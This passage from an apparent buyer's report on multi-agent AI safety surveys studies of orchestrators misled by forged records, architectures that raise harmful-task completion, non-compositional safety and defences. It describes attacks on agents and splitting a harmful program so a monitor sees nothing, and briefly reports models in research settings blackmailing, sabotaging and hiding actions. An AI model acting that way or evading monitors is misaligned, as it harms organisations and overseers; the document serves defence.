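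Some of these errors began with the orchestrator. In one case, the orchestrator assumed that a new novel was a film and sent its sub-agent to look for the film. In another, it rejected the correct date for a novel because it remembered a different one. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't open a website and didn't report the problem, so the orchestrator kept sending it back to the same site. Wang and Mannby's conclusion that the cause is "weakness, not merely delegation" therefore fits their forgeries better than it fits delegation in general. A buyer who pays for equally strong sub-agents can still get worse answers than one model working alone would give.

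### When the last model can see the source

Wang and Mannby also tested a chain of three agents. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, the worker wrote a report, and an *aggregator* used that report to answer the question. The five aggregators included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They made no mistakes in 780 trials when the worker was honest, but repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attacker had misled it.

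The aggregator had one report, no source and nothing in particular to suggest that the report was wrong. A careful person given the same material would probably have repeated the error too.

The researchers then gave the aggregators the original source along with the report. The attacker misled the workers as often as before, but the aggregators made no mistakes in 780 trials. A system can therefore be far safer than its least safe member.

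Access to the source protected weaker models too. In a related test of 13 models, another agent posed as an expert and cited evidence for the wrong answer. When the original passage was hidden, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong answer on 179 of 180 questions and Llama 3.1 8B on all 180. When they could see the passage, neither made any errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of the 13 that still gave wrong answers with the passage in view, on 90 of the 180 questions.

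Wang and Mannby tried three kinds of verification in a working coding harness, with 40 trials each.

| Instruction | Failures |
|---|---|
| No verification | 15/40 |
| The sub-agent must quote the original record | 3/40 |
| A checker knows only that the files may be unreliable | 1/40 |
| The orchestrator must read the record itself | 0/40 |

All three helped, but 40 trials are too few to rank them. Even after 40 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. The good result for simple suspicion is encouraging because the method requires almost no extra resources. But a buyer would also need to know how often a suspicious checker rejects genuine records, and whether the warning still works after an agent has read it a thousand times.

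In a simulation, a checker that quoted the source prevented all failures in three models. A checker that only stated the right answer worked about as well for two of them, but less well for GPT-4o mini.

### Whether safety tracks the minimum

In all three tests where Wang and Mannby measured both the whole system and its weaker model alone, the system failed less often. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a system's safety "largely tracks the minimum of all models within the system".

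With false authority, the system's failure rate was 90% of the way from the strong model's rate to the weak model's in Claude Code, and 76% of the way in Codex. In the test with combined methods, it was only 55% of the way. The system failed on 75 facts in that test, compared with 1 for Opus and 136 for Haiku, so using Opus as the orchestrator prevented nearly half the failures Haiku had alone.

In the same test, the system failed on 42% of the facts that Haiku, the weak model, got wrong alone and on 41% of those it got right. Knowing which questions Haiku failed would therefore have given a buyer almost no help in predicting where the system would fail. Chance explains some of this, since repeated trials on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time. Haiku was also doing a different job when it wrote a report than when it answered alone.

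The main results come from forgeries that strong models could detect. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that the damage occurs when a careful reader would catch the forgery but the model reading the file doesn't. In six other tests, strong models that read the files themselves failed in 684 of 1,080 trials. Sol accepted one type of forgery 172 times out of 180 without a sub-agent. When the researchers removed the signs of forgery from that type, Opus failed on 175 of 180 facts when it worked alone and on 173 when it relied on Haiku, so a better sub-agent could hardly have helped. By contrast, Codex resisted repeated false claims in all 180 trials, whether or not it delegated.

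The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code they removed the orchestrator's access to the files, and in Codex they told it to use a sub-agent. An orchestrator that is free to choose might read some files itself. If Opus delegated a random tenth of the questions in the test with combined methods, the failure rate would be about

> 0.1 × 41.7% + 0.9 × 0.6% = 4.7%

The weak model's influence therefore depends on how much of the reading it does. All these rates apply only when a forgery is present, which is rare in ordinary work, so a buyer can't use them as the system's failure rate in a normal month.

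A further problem for the claim is that the "least safe" model changes with the kind of attack. Wang and Mannby ran simulations with 18 models, in which the false claim came either in a forged document or as a bare assertion from another agent. The models had no files to search for themselves. These are the failure rates for five of them:

| Model | Forged document | Another agent's assertion |
|---|---|---|
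| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 13% |

Models that resisted other agents tended to accept forged documents. Across all 18 models, the correlation between the two resistance rankings was −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Some of the most capable models were the worst at resisting forged documents. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Claude Sonnet 5 would make a system safer against one attack and more vulnerable to the other.

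Sol and Terra differ in a similar way. Terra resisted hidden instructions slightly better than Sol did in OpenAI's August tests, but in the Codex test with false authority, Terra accepted the forgery on 58 facts and Sol on none.

When agents discuss a question as equals, the stronger model may have more influence than the weaker one. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents play a game in which they repeatedly told each other one of three meaningless labels. The agents were split equally among a large, a medium and a small model, and each model started with its own label. In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the large model's label. In games between two models, the larger one won 67% to 83% of the time. Games between models of similar size from different families had no clear winner.

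The labels had no right answer, so the experiment measured influence, not safety. It still suggests that in a discussion where models have equal roles, a buyer should worry about a compromised strong model at least as much as about a weak one.

### How the arrangement changes what agents refuse

Some groups of agents are less safe than a single agent running the same model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to both single agents and groups. They tested 13 arrangements on tasks in a web browser, in code and on a desktop computer. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in five of the arrangements.

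| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one worker | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists without an orchestrator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No arrangement was safest in every setting. A group of agents without an orchestrator was safer than a single agent on browser tasks but less safe on coding tasks. The desktop figures are rough because 4.5% represents two tasks and 15.9% represents seven.

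An orchestrator with two specialists had the worst result in the browser, completing 38% of the harmful tasks, 3.8 times as many as the single agent. It also did slightly better on legitimate tasks (95% against 93%), so a buyer who tested only those would prefer the more dangerous arrangement.

Hagag and colleagues think that dividing the work hides its purpose. A specialist asked only to click a button can't tell that the click is part of a fraud. Agents in the group without an orchestrator could see the whole goal, and they refused more often in the browser. In code, the chain went from design to writing, review and testing, which may have made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification.

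However, when the researchers let all the agents see the full history of the work, results clearly improved in only one of six combinations of arrangement and task.

The choice of model still mattered a great deal. The researchers tested six models in the browser, three on the desktop and two in code. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%, however the researchers divided the work. Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. Splitting up the work therefore increased harmful completions more for weaker models. But every group ran a single model, so the study doesn't show how one weak model would affect a group of strong ones. It also covers only harmful requests from users, not instructions or false records planted by outsiders.

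Groups of agents looked safer in an earlier study, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single GPT-4o agent with five group designs on four sets of harmful requests. The group completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent in 12 of 19 comparisons, but results varied widely between designs. On one set of code tasks, the single agent completed 62.5%, a group built with Microsoft's Magentic-One completed 83.7%, and a decentralized group built with the LangGraph toolkit completed 24.5%.

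A low completion rate can reflect incompetence as well as caution. That LangGraph group took harmful actions without finishing the job in another 41% of cases. The two studies don't justify a general rule that groups are either more or less safe than single agents.

Arora and colleagues also recorded which agent refused and whether the refusal had any effect. On one set of requests, a group built with OpenAI's toolkit carried on in 44% of cases after its planner had refused or given a warning. Magentic-One had no instruction to stop when its planner refused to make a plan, so it called the sub-agents anyway, and most of them refused. An agent's refusal can protect the group only if the harness stops the task when that agent refuses.

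A model's safety can also depend on its role. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen3 30B, a much smaller model, on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests. As the planner in a group built with OpenAI's toolkit, GPT-4o stopped 87% of the tasks. Qwen stopped only 6% as planner, but Qwen sub-agents stopped another 59%. On harmful code tasks, though, in about 90% of cases or more, no Qwen agent in either role objected.

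Agents may also neglect safety because each leaves it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that in most tests, teams of cooperative agents did worse on safety goals than the same model working alone. Better models didn't consistently narrow the gap. Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which no agent treats the safety of the whole system as its own job. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a coordinator write down the safety requirements for the whole system. A small gap on one task didn't guarantee a small gap on another, so a buyer can't predict how a team of copies of a model will behave by testing one copy alone.

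### Two agents that are safe only when apart

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. Two papers from 2026 prove more generally that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe.

The proof in Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, uses agents that are much simpler than real ones. Suppose Messenger 1 sends the number 1 to another agent and then stops, while Messenger 2 sends the number 2. Cleaner 1 deletes a database if it receives a 1, and Cleaner 2 does so if it receives a 2. Otherwise, both cleaners do nothing. All four agents are safe alone, because the messengers can't delete anything and nobody sends the cleaners a number. The pairs behave differently:

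| | Cleaner 1 | Cleaner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger 1 | Deletes the database | Safe |
| Messenger 2 | Safe | Deletes the database |

A list of approved agents therefore cannot correctly separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. To allow both Messenger 1 with Cleaner 2 and Messenger 2 with Cleaner 1, the list must include all four agents. But it then also allows Messenger 1 with Cleaner 1, which deletes the database. A buyer could ban both cleaners, but would lose two pairs that work safely.

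One could reasonably object that the cleaners were never safe. A tester who sent them a few numbers would soon discover what they do, and a sensible standard would require an agent to be safe whatever message it receives.

Franco and Gershenson prove that even this stricter standard isn't enough. Any dangerous program can be split into two programs, neither of which does the same thing as the original. One agent can run the first and send its result to another agent, which runs the second. A monitor that watches only one agent detects nothing forbidden. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common in offices.

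Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simpler version based on what agents can do. If a harmful result requires two abilities, and one agent has only the first while another has only the second, neither can cause the harm alone, but together they can. For example, one agent may be able to read confidential files and the other to send email outside the company. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this kind of problem for decades. Ma and colleagues' simulated agents, which jointly overspent a shared limit, are an everyday example.

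Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, such as booking a trip only after checking both the price and the visa rules. But the figure suggests that abilities often combine in ordinary work and that the problem is a practical concern for buyers.

These proofs rule out certifying a group by testing its members separately, but they leave open the option of checking the whole group. Checking every combination of states soon becomes impractical as agents are added. If each agent can be in 1,000 states, two agents have up to a million combinations and four have up to a trillion. Spera's approach needs much less work if the buyer can name the dangerous combinations of abilities in advance. The buyer then puts all the agents' abilities in one list and looks for those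 combinations. Spera has a provisional patent on the method, but a small organization can do a simple version by hand.

In the example fleet, D can read personnel files but sends nothing outside the organization. A drafts letters to customers but can't read personnel files. If someone connects the two so that A can use D's summaries, confidential details about an employee could end up in a letter to a customer. Neither agent's row in the register would show this danger. To find it, the buyer has to treat all the agents that can send each other text as a single agent and check their combined permissions.

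## Limiting the harm the least safe model can do

A buyer can often reduce risk more by limiting what the least safe model can affect than by paying to replace it with a better one. In the example fleet, C's tagging mistakes cost about $1,000 a month if nothing acts on the tags, and about $1 million if B acts on them.

### Matching models to jobs by harm

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose handling each request according to the harm a mistake would do. They imagine an assistant that can use a cheap model to rewrite a meeting note. To look up a supplier's current return policy, it needs an up-to-date document, and to act on a customer's account, it may need a permission check and a person's approval.

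Their framework sets firm limits on severe harms, much like the minimum standards for choosing a model. It adds the expected cost of other failures to the model's bill, along with retries and human review:

> cost per task = running the model + retries + human review + expected cost of failures

Abbas and colleagues haven't tested the framework on a real system, but the formula is a useful reminder that fixing the damage caused by a cheap model can be expensive.

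The formula also shows when a better model is a waste of money. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. If each of C's 500,000 messages has 1,000 tokens and each tag has 10, Astra would cost at least $5,250 a month. Even a perfect tagger would save only $1,000, so the money is better spent on B.

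### Limiting data and permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives an example of an agent with too much access. A company lets a purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record the actions of a trusted agent.

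The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends. The system should check permissions at every request, not just at start-up. They also recommend giving separate roles to agents that read and agents that act, and preventing any agent from extending its own permissions.

These limits take staff time. If one in twenty of B's 5,000 monthly tasks needs temporary write access, and an engineer takes three minutes to grant it, granting access takes about 12.5 hours a month.

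The agencies go further and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the way the organization now runs B. A reasonable compromise is to let B change a copy of the database and have an engineer apply approved changes to the live one.

### Which link to cut first

The organization should first stop C's tags from starting work in B. It can do this the same day by changing a setting, and staff can then read the emails and start B's tasks themselves. If 2,000 tasks a month begin with a tag and each email takes two minutes to read, the reading will take about 67 hours a month and cost about $4,000 at $60 an hour.

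The table compares this remedy with others. It assumes, as before, that the link causes five wrong actions a month at $200,000 each. It also assumes that staff miss one bad start in ten and that a wrong action costs $2,000 if engineers can undo it.

| Remedy | Wrong actions a month | Cost of each | Monthly loss through the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Replace C with a model that makes half as many errors | 2.5 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
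| Staff approve each start | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Engineers can undo B's changes | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff approval and reversible changes | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

A better tagger helps least. Approval helps much more, but still leaves a loss five times as large as the loss from B's own mistakes. The assumed miss rate may be too low, since Abbas and colleagues cite research in which even experts relied too much on automated suggestions. Reversible changes take longer to set up because engineers have to practise restoring the data, but they also reduce the loss from B's own mistakes from $20,000 to $200 a month.

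Whoever approves an action should see the original email, not only C's tag or B's summary. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, models stopped repeating a misled worker's errors once they had access to the source. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The organization should also keep D's personnel summaries out of A's letters, and have managers read the original file before making any decision against an employee. If a tenth of D's 2,000 summaries lead to such decisions and each file takes ten minutes to read, the reading costs about $2,000 a month, as much as the expected loss from D's mistakes. It is still worth doing, because the estimated loss may leave out what a wrongly disciplined employee loses.

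### Treating models as possible insiders

In security work, an *insider* is someone with authorized access who could use it to do harm, deliberately or by accident. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues urge organizations with high-stakes deployments to treat AI models as insiders too. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) had already proposed applying lessons from personnel security to AI.

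Pistillo and colleagues give strong evidence that models have sensitive access, citing models on the Pentagon's classified networks and more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil. The evidence that models would misuse this access comes mostly from research settings, where models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, disclosed information without permission and tried to hide what they did. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models won't necessarily behave this way in real deployments, but cite occasional incidents outside the laboratory.

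The basic case for precautions holds even if models have no hidden motives, because the definition of an insider risk includes carelessness. A coding agent that deletes live data by mistake would qualify. But the claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is overstated. Unlike a person, a model can be put through thousands of trials before it is given a job, and it can fill fifty jobs at once. Apollo would also benefit if more organizations required the kind of tests it runs.

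The memorandum recommends testing models in the setting where they will be used, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if testing and monitoring miss something. It also recommends deciding in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access. A private buyer can make that decision in an afternoon, but continuous monitoring needs staff to read the alerts.

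The Pentagon, by contrast, argued in its January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by the defence think tank CNAS, 2026). Speed may matter that much in a war, but it is a weak reason for an ordinary company to give an agent permissions it doesn't need.

### Routers

A router can undo task assignments by sending a dangerous request to the cheapest model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral 7B. The routers sent most of the harmful prompts to Mistral, which cost less but complied with such prompts more often.

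Most routers rank models by a single quality score. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models on usefulness and security, which here includes refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for usefulness but ninth for security. The researchers then built a router that scores the two separately. On security requests from new sources, it closed 46% to 50% of the gap between random choice and a perfect router, while some existing routers did worse than random choice.

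However, a buyer can choose a model deliberately instead of at random. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared a safety router with a single model chosen in advance, using kinds of harmful request that neither method had seen. The median difference was zero, and in 82% to 91% of the model pools the router sent every request to the same model. A fixed model is therefore a sensible default for dangerous jobs, but harm can't be the only criterion for choosing it, because the lowest-harm model of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

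Routers generally judge each request in isolation, according to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), so a dangerous step in a long conversation or task may look routine. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that changing models mid-session raises or lowers performance by 4 to 13 percentage points. The buyer should keep one model for a whole task where possible, and remove any model below the job's minimum standard from the router's list. The buyer then gives up whatever the excluded models would have saved.

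### A fallback that breaks the minimum

Suppose B runs on GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud and switches to the older GPT-5.6 Sol when a request fails. The organization allows stray edits in at most 1% of tasks. In its tests, Astra made stray edits in 0.5% of tasks and Sol in 4% (both figures are invented).

If 5% of requests fail, as in Datadog's records, Sol takes over 250 of the 5,000 monthly tasks and makes 10 stray edits. Astra makes about 24 in the other 4,750. The combined rate is 0.7%, so a monthly report would show B within its limit even though Sol's own rate is 4%, four times the limit. In a day-long outage, Sol would make about seven stray edits, compared with about one if Astra had done the same work.

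The organization could instead send the failed requests to Astra on OpenAI's own service. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its tests at $3.26 for Astra, about 60% more than for Sol, which implies about $2.04 for Sol. If B's tasks cost the same, using Astra for all 250 would add about $300 a month but prevent about nine stray edits, which would cost about $875 to fix at $100 each. The safer fallback is therefore cheaper to run, though the organization would also have to set up and test a second connection.

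A second host doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model. Unless another model has passed B's tests, B should then stop and leave urgent work to the engineers. This would delay about 170 tasks each day.

A service that answers customers may not be able to wait. Suppose it uses Gemini 4 Carbon and has a 15% limit on guessing. Carbon's rate on Artificial Analysis' test is 11%. GPT-6 Astra would exceed the limit, at about 50%. Gemini 4 Argon meets it at 4%, but comes from the same developer as Carbon. Cohere's Command A+ meets it at 14%, but confirming this takes far more testing because the rate is so close to the limit. For an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 15%, the buyer would need about 7,700 questions that Command A+ doesn't get right, compared with about 50 for Argon. At 50 cents per answer, checking would cost $3,850 for Command A+ and $25 for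 Argon.

Suppliers sometimes switch models too. Anthropic's automatic checks can move a risky request from Opus 5 or 5.5 to a less capable model, or block it. The checks also cover files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so a customer's attachment could trigger a switch. Some fallbacks are designed to reduce risk, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged requests go to Opus 5 because it can give less help to someone with harmful aims. The buyer still has to test the fallback for the other harms that matter in its deployment. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the buyer names the fallback model, so it can at least choose one it has tested.

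### Retesting, suspension and replacement

A test result applies only to the system the buyer tested. These changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | Every minimum standard |
| New tool or permission | The harms it makes possible |
| New data source | Leaks and resistance to hidden instructions |
| New supplier or host | Safeguards, logs and the off switch |
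| New link between agents | The whole group, with its combined permissions |

To limit review time, the buyer can save a set of test cases and count how often the new system's action differs from the old one's. Abbas and colleagues propose this measure for outcomes such as answering, refusing, asking a person or carrying out an action. If 15 of 500 cases change and each takes five minutes to inspect, the review takes 75 minutes. The count doesn't detect answers that change from right to wrong, so the buyer also has to score the content and add some new cases. The buyer should run part of the test under heavy load, because an overloaded system may shorten the text the model sees or switch off a checker.

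Someone must also be able to stop the model. DIGIT reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to name the people accountable for an agent before connecting it to real systems, and to make sure they can intervene. For B, that person could be the engineer on duty, who shouldn't need permission from the department whose work will stop. Restarting B should require a second person and a passed test. Some suspensions will be unnecessary, and each will delay work.

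A buyer should rehearse replacing a model before it has to. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the general ranking in Artificial Analysis (2026) but was "currently unavailable". Twice a year, the organization could switch off B's main model for an afternoon and run the saved cases, then some low-risk work, on the replacement. Engineers should check that the replacement has the right permissions, that its logs work and that they can undo its changes. They should also revoke the old model's credentials and confirm that it can no longer reach the database. If two engineers each spend a day on every rehearsal, the total is four working days a year, much less than the weeks of extra engineering that most companies in Marshall's survey needed when they replaced a model.
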